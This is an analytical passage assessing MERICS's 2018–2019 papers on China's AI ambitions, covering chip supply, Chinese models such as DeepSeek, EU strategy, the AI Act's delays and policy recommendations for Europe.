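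MERICS's main example was ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In April 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks and recovered only after Washington lifted the ban that July. The case showed that the United States could halt a large Chinese technology company's main operations. It was weaker evidence about AI, which was not ZTE's main business, and it did not show what a Chinese company could do with several years to adapt.

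Ding took a similar view of the layers in June 2019, when he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He argued that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI, because the Americans had better research and talent and were stronger in the fundamental layers, such as chips. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg of MERICS knew of China's weakness in those layers but still told Europeans that China was "well on its way" to global leadership in key digital technologies.

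### China's position in 2025

US restrictions have tested Huawei for longer than they tested ZTE. In 2019 the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist, and further rules then cut it off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that had made its AI chips. Huawei redesigned the chips for SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, and came to lead a domestic supply chain. It survived, but at a large disadvantage. Chang and colleagues report that Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips in 2024, while the American company Nvidia sold more than a million of a single model, weakened to comply with export rules, in China alone. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek considered Huawei's best chip at the time inadequate for training its models. Huawei's software also crashed often, and developers hesitated to move their work to it.

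Manufacturing held Huawei back. Its 910C, the chip that DeepSeek found inadequate, was two older 910B chips packaged together because of limits on what Chinese factories could make. Chinese companies also built server-scale machines that rivalled Nvidia's in performance but needed significantly more chips and power. The extra power was easier to supply than the extra chips, since China had abundant energy and subsidised its price.

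The state has responded by putting more money into its main chip fund, which had 139 billion yuan in its first phase and 204 billion in its second. In 2024 the government announced a third phase of 340 billion. Chang and colleagues call the results mixed.

China did much better with AI models. In March 2025, five of the 20 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, were Chinese. DeepSeek's R1 ranked sixth. On SuperCLUE, a set of tests in Chinese, R1 came second to OpenAI's o3-mini. Chinese developers had learned from models and research that foreign companies published, and they worked mostly with free American programming tools that export controls do not cover. DeepSeek also found ways to train a strong model with less computing power, and it released its models for others to download, run and build on. The House of Cards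 diagram does not account for any of this, because it shows a weak lower layer as a threat to everything above it.

The chip shortage was more obvious when companies tried to offer the models to many users. In February 2025, testers of 18 platforms running R1 found long waits and many answers that broke off or never came. The two best platforms were American, and Chang and colleagues attribute their performance to better chips.

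MERICS's other two warnings were about talent and a bubble. Talent is now less of a problem. Citing figures for 2022, Chang and colleagues report that a quarter of the world's elite AI scientists had earned their first degree in China, and that more of them were staying there to work. The United States still had the largest pool, and Chinese companies still lacked specialists in some fields. The bubble warning was partly right. Up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused in 2025, and some start-ups had stopped training their own large models. Private investment also no longer looks like a Chinese strength. American venture investment in China fell from 14.4 billion dollars in 2018 to 1.3 billion in 2022.

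## How MERICS expected Chinese AI policy to affect Europe

The European Commission published its own AI strategy on 25 April 2018, nine months after the State Council issued the 2017 plan. In mid-2018 Arcesati, Meinhardt, Laha and Kopecký compared the two in a comment for MERICS, writing in their own names rather than the institute's. They concluded that Europe was falling behind and lacked the ambition to catch up. The two MERICS papers of 2019 described in more detail how Europe might lose, but much of their evidence came from industries other than AI.

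### The 2018 comparison of strategies

The four writers thought China and the Commission differed most strikingly in ambition. China's targets had set off a "frenzy" of competing pledges among local governments, while the Commission had fewer and lower goals. They expected the Chinese approach to waste vast resources, and did not think spending guaranteed breakthroughs, but they valued the approach for getting officials, researchers and companies to work on the same mission. They also praised the plan as a "wish list" that named the technologies China wanted without narrowly restricting the people who would develop them. Creemers had used a similar image as a criticism in 2017.

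The Commission planned to raise its AI investment under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, to 1.5 billion euros. It hoped this would help increase public and private investment by 20 billion euros by the end of 2020, and it later pledged another 2.5 billion from a new digital programme. The comment describes Tianjin's planned fund of 13 billion euros as unimaginable for many European countries, but the fairer comparison is with the Commission's 20 billion, which also mixes public and private money. Tianjin's fund was about two-thirds of that amount, which is still large for one city.

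China also directed incentives at its weak points, such as AI theory and core components, and its education ministry planned to train more specialists. Europe had a world-leading research community and strong robotics companies, but many of its best people left for more lucrative markets, and start-ups often could not grow at home. The four writers wanted the Commission to support priority sectors such as robotics. They thought some Chinese methods could work in Europe, including tax incentives for companies, cash rewards for researchers and easier visas.

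The four writers mainly argued that the EU could promote its AI standards effectively around the world only if it was itself a leader in AI. Two of the three sections in the Commission's strategy dealt with risks and only one with opportunities, an imbalance they thought would hold back European AI. Counting sections is a poor way to measure the balance, however. The State Council had also set goals for ethics and regulation at every stage of its plan, and the writers did not treat those goals as holding back Chinese AI.

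The MERICS researchers also worried about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which limits how companies use personal data and raises their legal risks. They gave no example of a product or company that the law had stopped.

### Data protection and the AI Act

Less than a year later, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg treated data protection as a strength. They thought stricter privacy and ethics rules could set Europe apart from the "data-greedy models" of China and give it a competitive edge. They wanted the EU to promote the GDPR as the trademark of its regulatory approach. They also reported that China had largely modelled its data rules on the GDPR but did little to limit the government's use of data. If so, the EU had influenced Chinese law without leading the digital industry. But Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg partly agreed with the 2018 comment, since they thought a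 more competitive digital industry would help Europe argue for its standards.

The EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and which became law in 2024, is a test of both views. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, calls it the first comprehensive legal framework for AI in the world. The act bans nine practices, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including those of the American companies OpenAI and Google. Europe was therefore able to make rules for the leading AI companies, at least in its own market, without leading in AI itself. The 2018 comment, however, was about influence on the rest of the world, which is harder to achieve.

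In 2026 the EU postponed some of the act's most demanding parts. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as machinery will follow on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that companies need. They published the first standard only in October 2026.

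Opinions differ on how much the amendment changed. The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), presents it as help for companies that keeps the law's main provisions. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) likewise warns companies that it is not a broad pause. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because Brussels had only bought time.

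The amendment partly supports the 2018 comment, since politicians defended the amendment as a way to protect Europe's competitiveness. But late technical standards do not show that privacy law held back European AI. The delay also does not support Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg's hope that strict rules would become a commercial advantage.

### Four ways to lose

In July 2019 Zenglein and Holzmann described four ways in which Chinese industrial policy was already affecting European industry and research.

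| Route | How Europe loses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changed markets | Chinese companies pull ahead in new technologies and aim to dominate the market | AI, electric vehicles, batteries |
| "Good enough" products | Cheaper Chinese goods compete with better European ones, including in other countries | Traditional high-tech industries |
| Research moves to China | European companies open laboratories where the new industry is growing | Electric vehicle research by BMW, Volkswagen and PSA |
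| Lower profits | State-backed competition leaves European companies less money for research | Solar panels |

The last route makes the others worse because European companies that earn less do less research, and Chinese companies then close the remaining gap faster. Zenglein and Holzmann pointed to solar panels, where seven of the ten largest manufacturers in 2019 were Chinese and the once-strong European industry had nearly disappeared.

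AI appears only in the first route, and without figures. Zenglein and Holzmann named no European AI company that had lost customers to a Chinese one. Their evidence came mainly from batteries, cars and solar panels, physical goods that a manufacturer with large factories and state support can sell more cheaply. It is less clear that the same would happen in AI. American companies already dominated digital services in Europe, so a Chinese competitor might have taken customers from them instead of from European ones. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wrote that Chinese companies could offer an alternative to the dominant American ones.

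Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg relied more on telecommunications, above all Huawei's part in building 5G networks. They also listed agreements closer to AI, the "smart city" deals in which Huawei supplied technology for public services such as traffic and policing. In Belgrade, outside the EU, Huawei had begun to install video surveillance with "intelligent analysis". In the German city of Duisburg, it had signed a memorandum on digital government and transport. The agreements showed that European cities were willing to buy from Huawei, but not that European AI companies had lost business as a result.

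Zenglein and Holzmann saw European companies taking research to China, while Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg reported that offshoots of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were increasingly bringing research to Europe, and that Huawei had at least 23 research centres there by 2018. The latter two saw a chance for cooperation, but also a risk that Europe would lose researchers and intellectual property. Whether such a centre harms Europe depends on who owns the results and where its researchers work afterwards, and neither paper had data on this for AI.

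### Foreign partners and the case of Germany

Zenglein and Holzmann also asked how the Chinese government treated different foreign companies. They sorted industries by their strategic importance to China and by how much of their production had already moved there. This gave three classes:

- Bargaining chips are companies in industries of low strategic value, such as restaurants and retail. China can open these markets as a concession in trade talks at little cost to its own plans. Carmakers had recently joined this class because China no longer needed their help with combustion engines.
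- Willing tech partners move advanced production and research to China in return for access to its market. In consumer electronics, China began with simple assembly and went on to make key components.
- Hard-to-get tech targets keep their most valuable work elsewhere. The government may attract them with better terms, or Chinese companies may buy them or license their technology. Zenglein and Holzmann added that China might also use espionage or hire away key staff.

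MERICS cited the German chemical company BASF as an example of better terms for foreign companies. BASF decided to build a $10 billion plant after China dropped the requirement for a Chinese partner. MERICS also reported that 58 percent of Chinese direct investment in Europe in 2018, by value, went to the core industries of Made in China 2025. Those industries range from farm machinery to medicine, so the figure is weak evidence about AI.

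Zenglein and Holzmann used Germany as their main example of a willing partner. The two governments had signed more than 90 cooperation agreements since 2011, and more than 50 German organisations had taken part in Chinese pilot projects for smart manufacturing. Germany was the only country with its own category in the official project lists. Zenglein and Holzmann thought that many German companies and research institutes underestimated the risk of helping their future competitors.

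This was good evidence of close cooperation in factory automation. Their overview of joint German and Chinese research lists AI only as "AI applications in robotics", under applied research. The three classes also fit AI less well than manufacturing, because a company that makes machines can keep its best factory at home, while much AI research is public and the field's most valuable employees can change jobs.

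### Four scenarios for Europe

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg's April 2019 paper grew out of a foresight paper that the European Commission's in-house think tank, the European Political Strategy Centre, ordered in autumn 2018. On 2 October 2018, MERICS held a workshop on how China would affect Europe's digital environment in 2030. Luís Viegas Cardoso of the centre took part, along with experts from government, industry and research.

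They based their scenarios on whether Europe would be united or divided and whether China would be cooperative or assertive.

| | Cooperative China | Assertive China |
|---|---|---|
| **United Europe** | Best case: Europe protects its interests and has productive relations with China | Competition: tougher European policy leads to confrontation |
| **Divided Europe** | No political response: Chinese companies continue to expand in Europe | Worst case: China and the United States leave Europe behind |

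In the best case, China would end its massive state support for large digital companies and protect intellectual property better. Chinese skill in digital business models could then complement European strength in industrial AI. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg thought Beijing would be more likely to agree to these reforms if its companies still depended on foreign components. In the worst case, China would become self-reliant and lead the world in technologies such as AI, while Europe would have to buy its networks and other critical systems from China or the United States.

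The scenarios have no probabilities, and they depend on more than the two conditions. The worst case also requires China to overcome its economic problems and spend state money more effectively, and it could succeed or fail at both whether it is assertive or cooperative. The grid also omits American policy, although Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wrote that Europe's success would depend partly on its relations with Washington.

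### Recommendations and what became of them

Both papers recommended that the EU act together and support its own digital industry. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg recommended a joint approach to the security of 5G networks, stricter controls on exports that could help Chinese surveillance, and "red lines" for joint research. They suggested making access to the EU's digital market conditional for Chinese investors. They also wanted a task force to coordinate China policy, which could commission short research projects of the kind that institutes such as MERICS do.

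Zenglein and Holzmann recommended better funding for applied research, European standards for new technologies and mandatory reporting of publicly funded cooperation with China in sensitive fields. They advised Europe to rely less on critical Chinese components and to use China's dependence on foreign technology as leverage. They pointed to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which had restricted Chinese takeovers and research cooperation without a breakdown in trade.

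EU policy was already moving in this direction. *EU-China* (2019), a strategy paper of 12 March by the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief, described China as a partner for cooperation and negotiation, but also as an "economic competitor in the pursuit of technological leadership" and a "systemic rival" that promotes other models of government. It criticised Made in China 2025 for building up domestic champions behind protected markets, and argued that no member state could achieve its aims with China unless the EU was fully united.

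The Commission's text closely resembles the MERICS papers, but both papers appeared after it. MERICS may have delivered its foresight paper earlier, but that alone does not show that it influenced the drafters. The Hamburg research institute GIGA (2019) attributes the change mainly to business frustration that China had failed for years to keep its promises to open its economy. It also notes the growing American pressure on Europe at the time. Zenglein and Holzmann took the Commission's text as a starting point and asked for clearer limits on cooperation.

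Several recommendations later became policy, at least in part. EU governments agreed on common measures for 5G security in January 2020, and the EU extended its export controls on surveillance technology in 2021. Both MERICS and the Commission had hoped for progress on an investment agreement with China. Negotiators reached one in December 2020, but the European Parliament stopped work on it in May 2021 because of Chinese sanctions, which also targeted MERICS.

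The AI Act is the EU measure that most closely matches what MERICS recommended on AI. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg had called for transparency rules for algorithms that "rate and assess individuals". The Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025, but the EU has postponed other rules, including those for AI in hiring and credit decisions. The European standards that Zenglein and Holzmann wanted are also late. The Commission has added programmes to support the industry, including an AI Continent Action Plan and the AI Factories, which address the 2018 complaint that Europe paid too little attention to opportunities.

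Europe has still made more progress on rules than on products. The European Parliament's research service names models from OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral as examples of the large models that the AI Act covers. These are only examples, not a ranking, but they reflect a market in which Europe regulates mainly foreign suppliers.

### Was it a race?

One objection to the MERICS analysis is that talk of a race exaggerates the threat and makes useful cooperation harder. Creemers had already questioned the talk of world domination, and Ding had questioned the idea that China was about to overtake the United States. "Race" is also misleading in economic terms, because Europe would not necessarily lose if China succeeded. The 2018 comment mentions an estimate that AI could add 10 to 12 percent to Europe's GDP by 2030, and European hospitals and factories could make part of that gain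 with AI from abroad.

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg of MERICS wrote that China's high-tech rise was "not a threat to the EU per se" and that all sides could benefit from open and reciprocal cooperation. They saw the danger in China's pursuit of self-reliance. *China's bold ambitions to lead in digital technologies*, MERICS's summary of their paper, says China "could become a serious threat" if it continues on that path. Zenglein and Holzmann, also of MERICS, warned that cutting Europe off from Chinese innovation would damage Europe's own ability to innovate.

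This condition weakens the reassurance, because both papers described self-reliance as an established aim of Chinese policy. The disagreement is about what would change that aim. Zenglein and Holzmann wanted Europe to use China's need for foreign technology as leverage, but such pressure gives China more reason to make the technology itself. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg recognised this problem in their "competitive" scenario, in which protective European measures provoke a more assertive response from Beijing. But China had pursued self-reliance before Europe took a tougher line, so a softer policy would not necessarily have ended it.
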